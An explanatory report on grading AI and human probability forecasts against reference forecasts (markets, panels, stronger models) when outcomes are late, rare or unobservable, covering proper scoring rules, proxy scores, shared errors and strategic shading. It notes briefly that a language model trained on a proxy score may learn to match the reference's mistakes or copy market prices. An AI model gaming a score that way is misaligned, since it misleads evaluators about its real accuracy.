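# Grading AI Probability Judgments Against Other Forecasts When Outcomes Are Missing

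## Why some probability judgments cannot be graded by outcomes

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Evaluators normally wait for the outcome, record it as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and measure how far the stated probability was from that number. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), for example, tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast public events. For some questions, however, the outcome comes too late to be useful or never comes. Evaluators then grade the forecaster (the person or model that gives the probability) against a second forecast, called the reference forecast, instead of the outcome. The reference forecast can also be wrong, which causes most of the method's difficulties.

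Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, but more expensive models gave higher figures. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a short chunk of text) put the risk at 7.0%, and one priced at $16 put it at 13.2%. The difference matters to an official setting this year's budget for precautions, because the higher figure nearly doubles the value of any precaution that removes a fixed share of the risk. Outcomes cannot show the official which model to trust, because the question has no closing date and nobody would be left to grade the answers after extinction.

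Polling the other models does not help much. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and judged the answers unlikely to be independent of what humans had already written. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question also disagreed, with the middle 90% of their estimates running from 0% to 70%. The official might favor the expensive model because it is probably more capable, but its capability on other tasks does not show how accurate it is on this one.

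### How an outcome grades a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. A scoring rule reflects both calibration and the ability to make such distinctions by assigning a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. In this report, lower scores are always better.

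Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggeration. One such rule scores a forecast by its distance from the outcome, with smaller distances being better. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a distance of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but reporting 100% lowers the expected distance to 0.30. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

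Brier's solution was to square the distance. If y is the forecast and ω the outcome, the Brier score is (y − ω)². Now let θ be the true probability of the event. With probability θ the score is (1 − y)², and with probability 1 − θ it is y², so the expected score is

θ(1 − y)² + (1 − θ)y² = y² − 2θy + θ = (y − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

The term (y − θ)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when y = θ. The term θ(1 − θ) measures the event's unpredictability, which no forecaster can reduce. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 on a fair coin and 0.09 on an event with a 10% chance. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues therefore warn in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) against comparing the average scores of forecasters who answered different questions.

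The other common proper rule is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value splits in a similar way, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) notes for weather forecasts. One part is the entropy of the event, which again measures its unpredictability, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability.

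Both rules rank the true probability first, but they can rank other forecasts differently. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters, one who reports 0.79 and one who reports 0.6.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (the truth) | 0.2100 | 0.6109 |
| 0.79 | 0.2181 | 0.6332 |
| 0.60 | 0.2200 | 0.6325 |

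Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.70, and two forecasters give it 0.60 and 0.79. The 0.79 forecast has the better expected Brier score because it misses by 0.09 rather than 0.10. But it has the worse expected log score, because that rule depends on ratios, and 0.79 leaves only 0.21 for a non-event whose true probability is 0.30. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited observations. So even when outcomes are plentiful, an evaluator has to decide which errors matter most before ranking forecasters.

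### Outcomes that come late

Identifying good forecasters by their results takes many questions and time. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that an organizer with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This method doesn't work if the questions take years to resolve. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of whether humans will have traveled to Mars by 2030, where forecasters would have to wait until 2030 to be paid and trust that the organizer would still exist. *Long range subjective probability* covers forecasts that specialists made for the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which states would have nuclear weapons. Those questions became fully resolvable only in 2022.

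One way around the delay is to judge forecasters on questions that resolve soon and trust the most accurate ones on long-run questions. Some evidence on this approach comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) forecast threats to humanity. After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate participants did not differ consistently in their long-run estimates, so selecting the accurate ones would not have favored any particular answer. Short-run skill may still help with long-run forecasts, but nobody can check that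 yet.

A language model can also be tested on events that have already happened, which removes the wait for outcomes, but it may have read the answers in training. *Hindcast* (2026) notes that such a test rewards memory as readily as foresight. Questions that are still open avoid this problem, but grading them means waiting for the outcomes.

Evaluators can also check immediately whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigns each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader could profit from this contradiction whoever won, and the size of such profits measures the inconsistency. These measures correlated with the models' eventual Brier scores, so they can give early warning of inaccurate forecasts. However, they can't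 help the official choose between the two risk estimates, because a model could give either 7% or 13% and be consistent.

### Outcomes that are rare

Some questions resolve on time but provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions about independent disasters, one saying 1% every time and the other 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. An outcome of no disasters is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the lower rate. An evaluator who began by considering the two rates equally likely would end up only about 71% confident in the lower one, even though the rates differ tenfold.

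The scores can also mislead, because the lower forecast always scores better when no disaster happens. Over 100 questions with a true rate of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has a 37% chance of beating one who says exactly 1%. A true rate of 1% becomes implausible by the usual 5% standard only after about 300 questions without an event, and a rate of 0.1% only after about 3,000. The same effect appeared in the 2022 tournament, where individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur.

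The choice of scoring rule matters more for very small probabilities than for those in the middle of the scale. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considers a true probability of 0.001, roughly the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Because the Brier score depends only on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, a forecast of zero does better on average than any forecast above 0.002. A forecaster who called the earthquake impossible would therefore beat one who put the risk at three times its true value. The log score gives an infinite penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens, which is partly why *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log-based rules for extreme risks. But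 the log score doesn't solve the problem of missing events, because after 100 questions with no disaster, it also favors a forecaster who said 0.1% over one who gave higher probabilities.

Forecasting tournaments have mostly avoided questions about very unlikely events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the US intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters known used questions that experts had placed between 10% and 90%. Those results therefore provide little evidence of skill at telling one chance in a hundred from one in a thousand. Skeptics conclude that probability estimates for catastrophes are not worth improving, since it may take centuries to learn who is calibrated, and history runs only once. Tetlock and colleagues answer that governments cannot prepare for every threat that someone can describe, and that choosing among threats already involves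 probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. This is a persuasive case for making the estimates, but it does not explain how to grade them.

### Outcomes that never come

Many of the questions that matter most for policy are about what an action would change. Answering them requires comparing the world with the action to the world without it, and only one of these will exist. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reciprocal Scoring* that questions about the causal effects of policies can therefore rarely be resolved, no matter how long one waits.

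Subtracting a forecast of COVID-19 deaths without a mask mandate from a forecast of deaths with one does not give the mandate's effect, because a government is more likely to impose a mandate when the epidemic is bad. This is true even though the actual death toll can be used to score whichever forecast's condition comes true. Suppose that a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, that they would kill 500,000 and 100,000 people without a mandate, and that a mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in either case. Suppose also that the government imposes it in 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones. A well-informed forecaster should then expect 414,000 deaths with a mandate and 140,000 without. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who took the difference for a causal effect would wrongly conclude that the mandate increases deaths.

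Karger and colleagues avoid the confusion by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. The difference between that forecast and a baseline estimates the policy's effect. But the reworded question can't be resolved, because no one can observe how the same epidemic would have gone under the other policy.

### What can take the outcome's place

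In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can verify and advises against using any of them when the truth is available. A reference forecast is second best to a known outcome, and evaluators can find one in four main places.

- **A market price.** Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability; *Hindcast* uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket in this way, alongside the outcomes.
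- **An expert panel.** The evaluator collects forecasts from specialists or superforecasters and takes their median, which forecasters under reciprocal scoring try to predict.
- **A stronger model.** The evaluator puts the same question to a more capable AI system and treats its probability as the standard for a weaker one.
- **The forecaster's peers.** The evaluator compares a model's answer with those of similar models, or, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), asks how well the answer helps another model to predict what the rest will answer.

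A score computed against any of these references is a proxy score. The reference's errors determine whether the score ranks forecasters as the outcome would have. In the simplest case, this depends on whether the reference is right on average.

### Measuring accuracy and giving an incentive

Witkowski and colleagues distinguish between using a proper score to measure who is more accurate and using it to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. When outcomes are known, one rule serves both purposes, even though their requirements differ.

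Giving forecasters an incentive to be honest takes very little outcome data. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper if the organizer applies it only with some probability. A funder who asks whether ten studies would replicate can therefore give forecasters a reason to answer all ten honestly while paying to repeat just one, chosen at random. A single result is nearly useless, however, for finding out which forecaster is best. In other cases the outcome will be perfectly clear, but the incentive fails. Lehmann imagines a manager who asks an adviser for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and who will pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm pays nobody, so an adviser who cares only about the money should say zero.

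Witkowski and colleagues concede that a reference built by averaging forecasts, used in place of the outcome, will be slightly biased in practice. They add that a forecaster could exploit the bias only by knowing what it was. The reference may therefore be good enough for measuring forecasters who don't know how it errs, but a poor incentive for those who have learned to anticipate its errors.

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) reports a conflict of this kind in computer experiments on students who grade each other's work. The methods whose rewards best reflected the quality of the grading were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting, although adding a statistical model of the graders improved some methods on both counts. A developer who only records a language model's proxy score needs it to measure well. If the developer also trains the model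 on the score, the score becomes an incentive too, and the model may learn to match the reference's mistakes.

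## When a fallible forecast can stand in for the outcome

A reference forecast can be wrong on every question and still be used to rank forecasters correctly if its errors average out to zero. Witkowski and colleagues formalized this idea with "proper proxy scoring rules", under which the true probability still gets the best expected score.

### The reference has to be right on average

As before, let θ be the true probability of the event and y the forecast. Let r be the reference, which could have come out differently: another set of experts might have joined the panel, or other traders might have been active that day. E[r|θ] is the average value of r when the true probability is θ, and Var(r|θ) is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. If the evaluator replaces the outcome in the Brier score with r, the expected score is

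E[(y − r)² | θ] = y² − 2y·E[r|θ] + E[r²|θ] = (y − E[r|θ])² + Var(r|θ).

The forecaster controls only y, which does not appear in Var(r|θ), so the expected score is lowest when y equals E[r|θ]. If E[r|θ] equals the true probability θ for every value of θ, the reference is unbiased and honest reporting is the best strategy. Where this equality fails, a forecaster who knows the true probability can get a better score by reporting the reference's average instead.

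Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the reference is 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half. A forecast of 0.3 always misses the reference by 0.1, so its squared error is always 0.01. A forecast of 0.2 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 0.04 the other half, which averages 0.02, and a forecast of 0.4 has the same average. The true probability therefore has the lowest average error of the three, even though the reference never equals it.

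Ordinary grading is the special case in which the reference is the outcome itself, which can only be 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 with probability θ, so its average is θ, although no single outcome equals the true probability of an uncertain event. Its variance is θ(1 − θ), and putting that into the formula above gives the expected Brier score from the previous section.

The two kinds of grading differ only in the variance term. That term is the same for everyone who answered the question, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from another's, but it remains in each individual score. In the example, a perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.01 against the reference and 0.21 against the outcome. An evaluator who graded one model against a panel and another against outcomes could easily mistake this gap for a difference in skill.

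The result also depends on what the forecaster knows about the reference. Witkowski and colleagues assume that forecasters may know how the reference behaves in general but not the value it will take. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, similarly require that the reference for an economic forecast be right on average given everything known when the forecast was made. Otherwise, forecasters could predict its errors. For instance, someone who knows that a single large bet pushed up a market price this morning can improve their proxy score by moving their forecast toward that price.

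### Which scoring rules work with an unbiased reference

The log score needs the same condition. Scored against a reference, a forecast of y receives

−r log y − (1 − r) log(1 − y),

which is the penalty for a "yes" weighted by r plus the penalty for a "no" weighted by 1 − r. Because r appears only as a multiplier, averaging the score simply replaces r with E[r|θ]. If the reference is unbiased, the result is exactly the expected log score against the outcome, with no extra variance term.

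The absolute distance between forecast and reference is a common measure of how closely a model tracks a market or a panel, but it can favor the wrong forecast even when the reference is right on average. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.10, and the reference is 0.05 in 80% of cases and 0.30 in the other 20%. The reference averages 0.10, but a forecast of 0.05 is closer to it on average (a distance of 0.05) than the correct forecast of 0.10 is (a distance of 0.08).

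| Forecast | Expected squared distance | Expected absolute distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the truth) | 0.0100 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.050 |

Absolute distance rewards forecasters for matching the reference's median, here 0.05, while squared distance rewards matching its mean. References for unlikely events will often be lopsided like this, because estimates of a probability near zero can be too high by more than they can be too low.

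Hoga and Dimitriadis identify all the scoring rules that preserve the size of the gap between two forecasters' scores when the target is noisy. These rules belong to the Bregman class, which includes squared error and the log score, and under which the difference between two forecasters' scores is a linear function of the target. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, had earlier asked which rules preserve the ranking of financial forecasts under the same condition. That is a weaker requirement, because the ranking could stay the same while the gap shrank until nobody could detect it. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that the same rules meet both requirements.

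### Why a reference can be more precise than an outcome

An unbiased reference can also identify the better forecaster from fewer questions than outcomes can. For two forecasts y₁ and y₂, the difference in scores is

(y₁ − r)² − (y₂ − r)² = y₁² − y₂² − 2r(y₁ − y₂).

Only the last term varies with r, so the variance of the difference is 4(y₁ − y₂)² times the variance of the target. The target's variance is θ(1 − θ) if it is an outcome and Var(r|θ) if it is a reference. If the true probability is 0.3 and the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1, these variances are 0.21 and 0.01.

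Suppose one forecaster says 0.3, which is correct, and another says 0.4. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.01 per question on average. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092 when the forecasts are scored against outcomes, so the evaluator needs about 336 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. The standard deviation is 0.02 when they are scored against the reference, so 16 questions are enough.

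An unbiased reference between 0 and 1 is never noisier than the outcome. Every number in that range is at least as large as its square, so E[r²|θ] cannot exceed θ, and the reference's variance cannot exceed θ − θ², which is the outcome's variance. An evaluator who was certain that a reference was unbiased, and that its errors were unrelated to the forecasts and to each other, would therefore have reason to prefer it even when outcomes were available. Lehmann's advice to use the truth whenever possible still makes sense, because evaluators are rarely certain of either condition.

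The gain is largest for rare events. With 100 outcomes, a forecast of 0.1% still had a 37% chance of beating the correct 1%. With an unbiased reference whose standard deviation is half a percentage point, the lower forecast wins only if the average reference falls below 0.55%, halfway between the two forecasts. If the reference's errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance of this is well under 1% after just ten questions. But it is hard to find an unbiased reference for one-in-a-hundred events and to show that it is unbiased.

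Finance researchers have used this effect for years, because nobody can directly observe how volatile a price was on a given day. The square of the day's return is an unbiased but very noisy measure of volatility, and the sum of squared five-minute returns is much steadier. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, simulated 1,000 daily forecasts from each of four models, one of which had the same form as the process that generated the data. With daily returns as the target, that model's lead over the other three was not statistically significant (test statistics between 0.8 and 1.0). With five-minute returns, the lead was significant at the 1% level (test statistics between 3.5 and 4.0). Better data helped less consistently on real Bitcoin prices, making only a slight difference under squared error but a considerable one under a scoring rule common in volatility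 forecasting.

Noise matters for training models as well as for ranking them. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained a small language model in three ways on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version earned rewards for getting close to the answer. For the second, Levy replaced the answer with a random outcome, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. The third earned rewards only for formatting its answers properly. After 512 problems, the first version was right about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%, so training on single random outcomes worked no better than rewarding formatting alone. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the training method included a step since found to harm calibration, which weakens the results for outcome-based training.

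Levy also trained models on prices from Polymarket. The models' forecasts were closer to those prices than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were, but this does not show that they predicted events better, because the same prices served as the standard.

Developers rely on a similar effect in distillation, where they train a small model on the probabilities produced by a larger "teacher" model. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a teacher's probabilities vary less than yes-or-no labels but may be biased. The best teacher is therefore the model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, not necessarily the model with the highest accuracy.

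### Building a reference from a crowd

The theory provides no way to find an unbiased reference. Averaging many people's forecasts, the obvious approach, tends to give probabilities too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with the two rates equally likely at the start. Two people each flip the coin once in private and then forecast the next flip.

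Someone who sees heads should think the coin is four times as likely to be the 80% kind as the 20% kind. Their forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both people see heads, both forecast 0.68, and so the average is also 0.68. But two heads make the 80% kind sixteen times as likely as the other, so the right joint forecast is (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2, or about 0.76. Each person's forecast was reasonable given one flip, but averaging them doesn't account for the pair having seen two.

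The extremized mean corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%. If ȳ is the average forecast, the extremized mean is

ȳ^α / (ȳ^α + (1 − ȳ)^α),

where α sets the strength of the push. An α of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and in the coin example an α of about 1.56 turns 0.68 into the correct 0.76. The right value depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both people had watched the same flip, their agreement would add nothing and α should be 1. Too large a value also causes errors: an α of 2 would turn 0.68 into 0.82.

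### Unbiased and calibrated references

Witkowski and colleagues call the extremized mean unbiased in this example. That is correct if the "true probability" means the best forecast anyone could make from the two flips, but not if it means how often the coin lands heads. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives the pair two heads 64% of the time, one head and one tail 32% of the time, and two tails 4% of the time. The joint forecasts in those cases are 0.76, 0.50 and 0.24. Weighted by those frequencies, they average 0.66 rather than 0.80.

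The joint forecast is still calibrated, because heads comes up 76% of the time when the forecast is 0.76. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) discusses the general conflict between making the best use of the evidence and being unbiased. An estimate can do both only if it has no error. With limited evidence, a sensible forecaster stays fairly close to the starting estimate, which pulls the average toward the middle whichever coin it is.

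A calibrated reference can fairly grade forecasters whose information it already includes, but it can penalize those who know more. A member of the pair who has seen heads thinks there is a 68% chance that the other person saw heads too. They therefore expect the reference, which is the pair's joint forecast, to average 0.68 × 0.76 + 0.32 × 0.50, or 0.68. This matches their own belief, so they expect to score best by reporting it honestly. But someone who has inspected the coin and knows that it lands heads 80% of the time expects the reference to average 0.66, and would get a better score by reporting 0.66 than by reporting 0.80.

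### The Good Judgment Project test

Witkowski and colleagues tested the extremized mean on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected geopolitical forecasts for the US intelligence community. The questions came from the project's third year and included whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for German chancellor. They averaged each person's forecasts from the first week of a question, which left 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. They set α to 2, the value that had worked best in earlier seasons.

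They then looked at 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and used the outcomes to decide which forecaster was better. They then drew a second set of one to 30 questions and checked how often the proxy score on that set favored the same forecaster. For comparison, they also used the outcomes to grade the forecasts in the second set.

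Thirty outcomes are too few to settle which forecaster is better, since two sets of 30 put the same forecaster ahead only 71% of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability c, the probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is c² + (1 − c)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives c ≈ 0.82. The same calculation gives an estimate of how often the proxy score was right from its rate of agreement.

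| Method of grading 30 questions | Agreement with 30 other outcomes | Estimated chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 71% | 82% |
| Extremized mean | 65% | 73% |

With 30 questions, the proxy score was less accurate than grading by outcomes, but an evaluator could have computed it months earlier, after the first week of forecasting. It was slightly more accurate with four or fewer questions. The 210 pairs may have come from as few as 21 people, all unusually active forecasters, so the evidence is narrower than the number of pairs might suggest.

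The lead changed because averaging over many questions reduces noise but not bias. With one question, noise is the main problem. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and two forecasters say 0.3 and 0.5. If they are scored against the outcome, the worse forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. If they are scored against an unbiased reference whose errors are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse forecaster wins only when the reference exceeds 0.4, which is about 16% of the time. Even a somewhat biased reference may do better than a single outcome.

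Adding questions reduces the noise from outcomes but not the bias in the reference forecast. If that bias reversed the ranking of one pair in five, more questions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking of those pairs. The proxy score could not exceed 80% accuracy, while outcome-based grading would approach 100%. The Good Judgment results fit this pattern: the proxy score's accuracy rose more slowly from the fifth question on and seemed to be leveling off below that of outcomes, a sign of the slight bias that Witkowski and colleagues expected. The bias may come from their use of the same α for every question, even though forecasters probably shared more information on some questions than on others.

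The proxy score was better at predicting which forecaster would turn out more accurate on the questions it had graded. It was right 71% of the time, as often as predictions based on outcomes from 30 other questions. An organizer can therefore use it to give the better forecasters more weight while the questions are still open.

Other studies suggest that crowd-based grades measure skill well. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that, among 894 participants, comparisons with other people's forecasts measured ability more efficiently than outcome scores did. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups chosen by such comparisons, and sometimes individuals, could approximate the accuracy of much larger crowds.

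Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested proxy scores on 14 sets of human forecasts. As the reference, they used a statistical model of the forecasters' answers instead of the extremized mean. They then averaged the predictions of the forecasters with the best proxy scores. On one set of 50 questions, where the majority was right 76% of the time, this average had a Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the whole crowd. The paper uses a doubled version of the Brier score, so its figures are twice those given here.

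On another set of 50 questions, the majority was right only 58% of the time, and the selected forecasters did no better than the whole crowd, with both groups scoring about 0.23. The proxy score gave better marks to forecasters who agreed with the reference, but the reference scored 0.30 on these questions, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Four other ways of choosing forecasters without outcomes, including surrogate scoring rules, which correct for a noisy answer's error rates, brought the score down to between 0.16 and 0.18.

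## How errors in the reference distort the grade

The errors of an unbiased reference cancel over many questions. Real references also have errors that don't cancel. For example, every member of a panel may have read the same misleading report. How much these errors distort the grades depends on whether the forecasters being graded make them too.

### The parts of a proxy score

The gap between a forecast and the reference, y − r, equals the forecaster's error minus the reference's error, or (y − θ) − (r − θ). Squaring this and averaging over all the questions in a test gives

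E(y − r)² = E(y − θ)² + E(r − θ)² − 2E[(y − θ)(r − θ)].

The evaluator wants to know E(y − θ)², the forecaster's average squared error. The term E(r − θ)² is the reference's average squared error, which is the same for every forecaster. The product (y − θ)(r − θ) is positive when the forecaster and the reference miss in the same direction, and because it is subtracted, these shared errors improve the forecaster's score.

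Weather researchers cannot observe the whole atmosphere, so they often check a forecast against an "analysis", an estimate of the actual weather that combines observations with an earlier forecast. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, derive the same decomposition and warn that this practice can understate forecast errors, because some of those errors carry over into the analysis.

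Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020), in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, write the shared term as twice the correlation between the two sets of errors, multiplied by the typical size of each (the square root of the average squared error). If the forecaster and the reference both have a typical error of 0.10 and their errors are uncorrelated, the expected proxy score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With the forecaster's accuracy unchanged, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected score to 0.01, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.002.

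### Copying and the ceiling

A perfect forecaster always reports θ, so their proxy score is the reference's mean squared error, E(r − θ)². A forecaster who copies the reference scores zero, the best possible score, so the proxy score can't show that anyone is more accurate than the reference. Moving a forecast toward the reference improves its grade, but moving it past the reference toward the truth makes the grade worse. In an extreme example from Hotta and colleagues, a weather system that ignored all observations and used its own forecast as the analysis would appear to make no errors.

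Language models can copy a reference without anyone intending it, because market prices and crowd forecasts appear in training data and search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that this makes a comparison between a model and a market circular. Copying can also score well on a benchmark. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), repeating the market price scored about 81.5 out of 100.

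The ceiling can hide useful information even in forecasts that are less accurate than the reference. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared four language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions whose outcomes were known. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts'. But combining the models with those forecasts improved the forecasts' score by 3.35%, with larger corrections where a market or crowd had few participants. Some of the models' disagreements therefore corrected real mistakes, but a proxy score against the existing forecasts would have counted every disagreement as the model's error.

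### How much shared errors can matter

Hotta and colleagues measured the effect of shared errors by running two copies of the Japan Meteorological Agency's forecasting system. The copies used the same model and observations but had independent starting points. The researchers graded the first copy's forecasts against its own analysis and then against the second copy's. Both comparisons used the same forecasts, so any difference in the scores came from the reference.

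Scores were significantly worse against the second copy's analysis for forecasts up to about two days ahead, and for some measures of temperature and humidity the difference lasted three days or more. On one standard measure a day ahead, the difference was about as large as the effect of using a type of satellite instrument. This comparison still misses some of the shared error, because both copies used the same model and so had the same biases.

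Shared errors can also make an improvement look like a setback. Hotta and colleagues cite a case in which new observations from poorly covered regions seemed to make forecasts worse, although the forecasts fitted the observations better. New observations can move the analysis away from errors it shared with the forecast, and the grade then starts to count those errors.

The ranking of two sets of forecasts can reverse when each is graded against its own reference. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere, and uses those estimates as the starting point for an existing forecasting model. These forecasts were mostly less accurate than the ones the same model made from ERA5, a standard record of past weather, when both were graded against ERA5. But when the researchers graded each set against the source of its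 starting data, HealDA or ERA5, the HealDA forecasts scored up to about 20% better than the ERA5 ones on some temperature and humidity measures.

This happened because HealDA's estimates contained less fine detail and were easier to match. Grading every system against them made humidity forecasts look as accurate as forecasts made 12 to 24 hours closer to the event. Measures that depend mainly on large-scale patterns barely changed. The same thing could happen with probabilities. If a cautious panel answered 50% to every question, any model that did the same would get a perfect grade.

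### When the better forecaster gets the worse grade

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.90 and the reference says 0.70. Model A says 0.88 and model B says 0.72.

| Model | Forecast | Squared distance from the truth | Squared distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.0324 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.0004 |

Model A's squared error is 1/81 of model B's, but its proxy score is 81 times as large because the shared term in the decomposition lowers model B's score more. The reference's error adds 0.04 to both scores. Model B misses the truth by 0.18 in the same direction as the reference, so the shared term subtracts 0.072 from its score. Model A misses by only 0.02, so the shared term subtracts 0.008.

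A simple rule identifies the cases where this happens. If m is the midpoint of the two forecasts, the difference in their proxy scores is

(y_A − r)² − (y_B − r)² = 2(y_A − y_B)(m − r).

Replacing r with θ gives the difference in their true squared errors. When the forecasts' midpoint m lies between θ and r, and only then, the two differences have opposite signs and the ranking reverses. If the reference varies, the same condition applies to the expected ranking, with the reference's average value in place of r. In the example, m is 0.80, which lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The log score has a similar switching point, about 0.81 for these two forecasts.

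Even a poor reference can rank some forecasters correctly. A reference of 0.70 correctly favors a forecast of 0.60 over one of 0.50 because the reference and the true probability are both above the forecasts' midpoint of 0.55. This reference can separate bad forecasts from mediocre ones, but not mediocre forecasts from excellent ones.

Over many questions, reversals in one direction can offset reversals in the other. The average gap between two proxy scores is the true gap minus 2E[(y_A − y_B)(r − θ)]. The reference's errors, r − θ, therefore affect the overall ranking only if they tend to have the same sign as the forecasters' disagreements, y_A − y_B, or tend to have the opposite sign. This is likely when one forecaster relies on the same sources as the reference and the other doesn't.

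### Reporting what the reference will say

A forecaster who can predict the reference's errors may gain by misreporting. Suppose someone believes an event has a 0.9 probability but expects the reference to be 0.7 on average. Their expected squared loss against the reference is 0.04 higher if they report 0.9 than if they report 0.7. Moving a report from one's belief toward the expected reference is called strategic shading.

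Private information creates this incentive even if nobody is careless or biased. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language that the other forecasters probably haven't seen. The article should change the forecaster's belief, but using it would move their report away from the group's. Lehmann notes that proxy scoring can encourage honesty if forecasters think the combined estimate is better than their own belief, but this forecaster has good reason to think it isn't.

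The previous section's example of two people who each flip a coin in private shows how far shading can go. Suppose the evaluator scores each person by the squared distance between their report and the other's. Someone who sees heads believes that the next flip has a 0.68 chance of heads and that the other person has a 0.68 chance of having seen heads. If the other person is honest, their report will average 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.56, so 0.56 is the best report. But the other person can reason in the same way, which lowers the best report to about 0.52. If both keep reasoning this way, they end up reporting 0.50 regardless of what they saw.

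Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove a general version of this result. Rewarding two people for giving similar answers can reveal what both know and know that they both know, but not everything each knows privately. In a game that rewards matching labels for a picture, a player who recognizes a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player may not recognize it. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, makes a related objection, that reciprocal scoring gives forecasters no direct incentive to predict reality. Sempere compares it to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to guess what others will choose.

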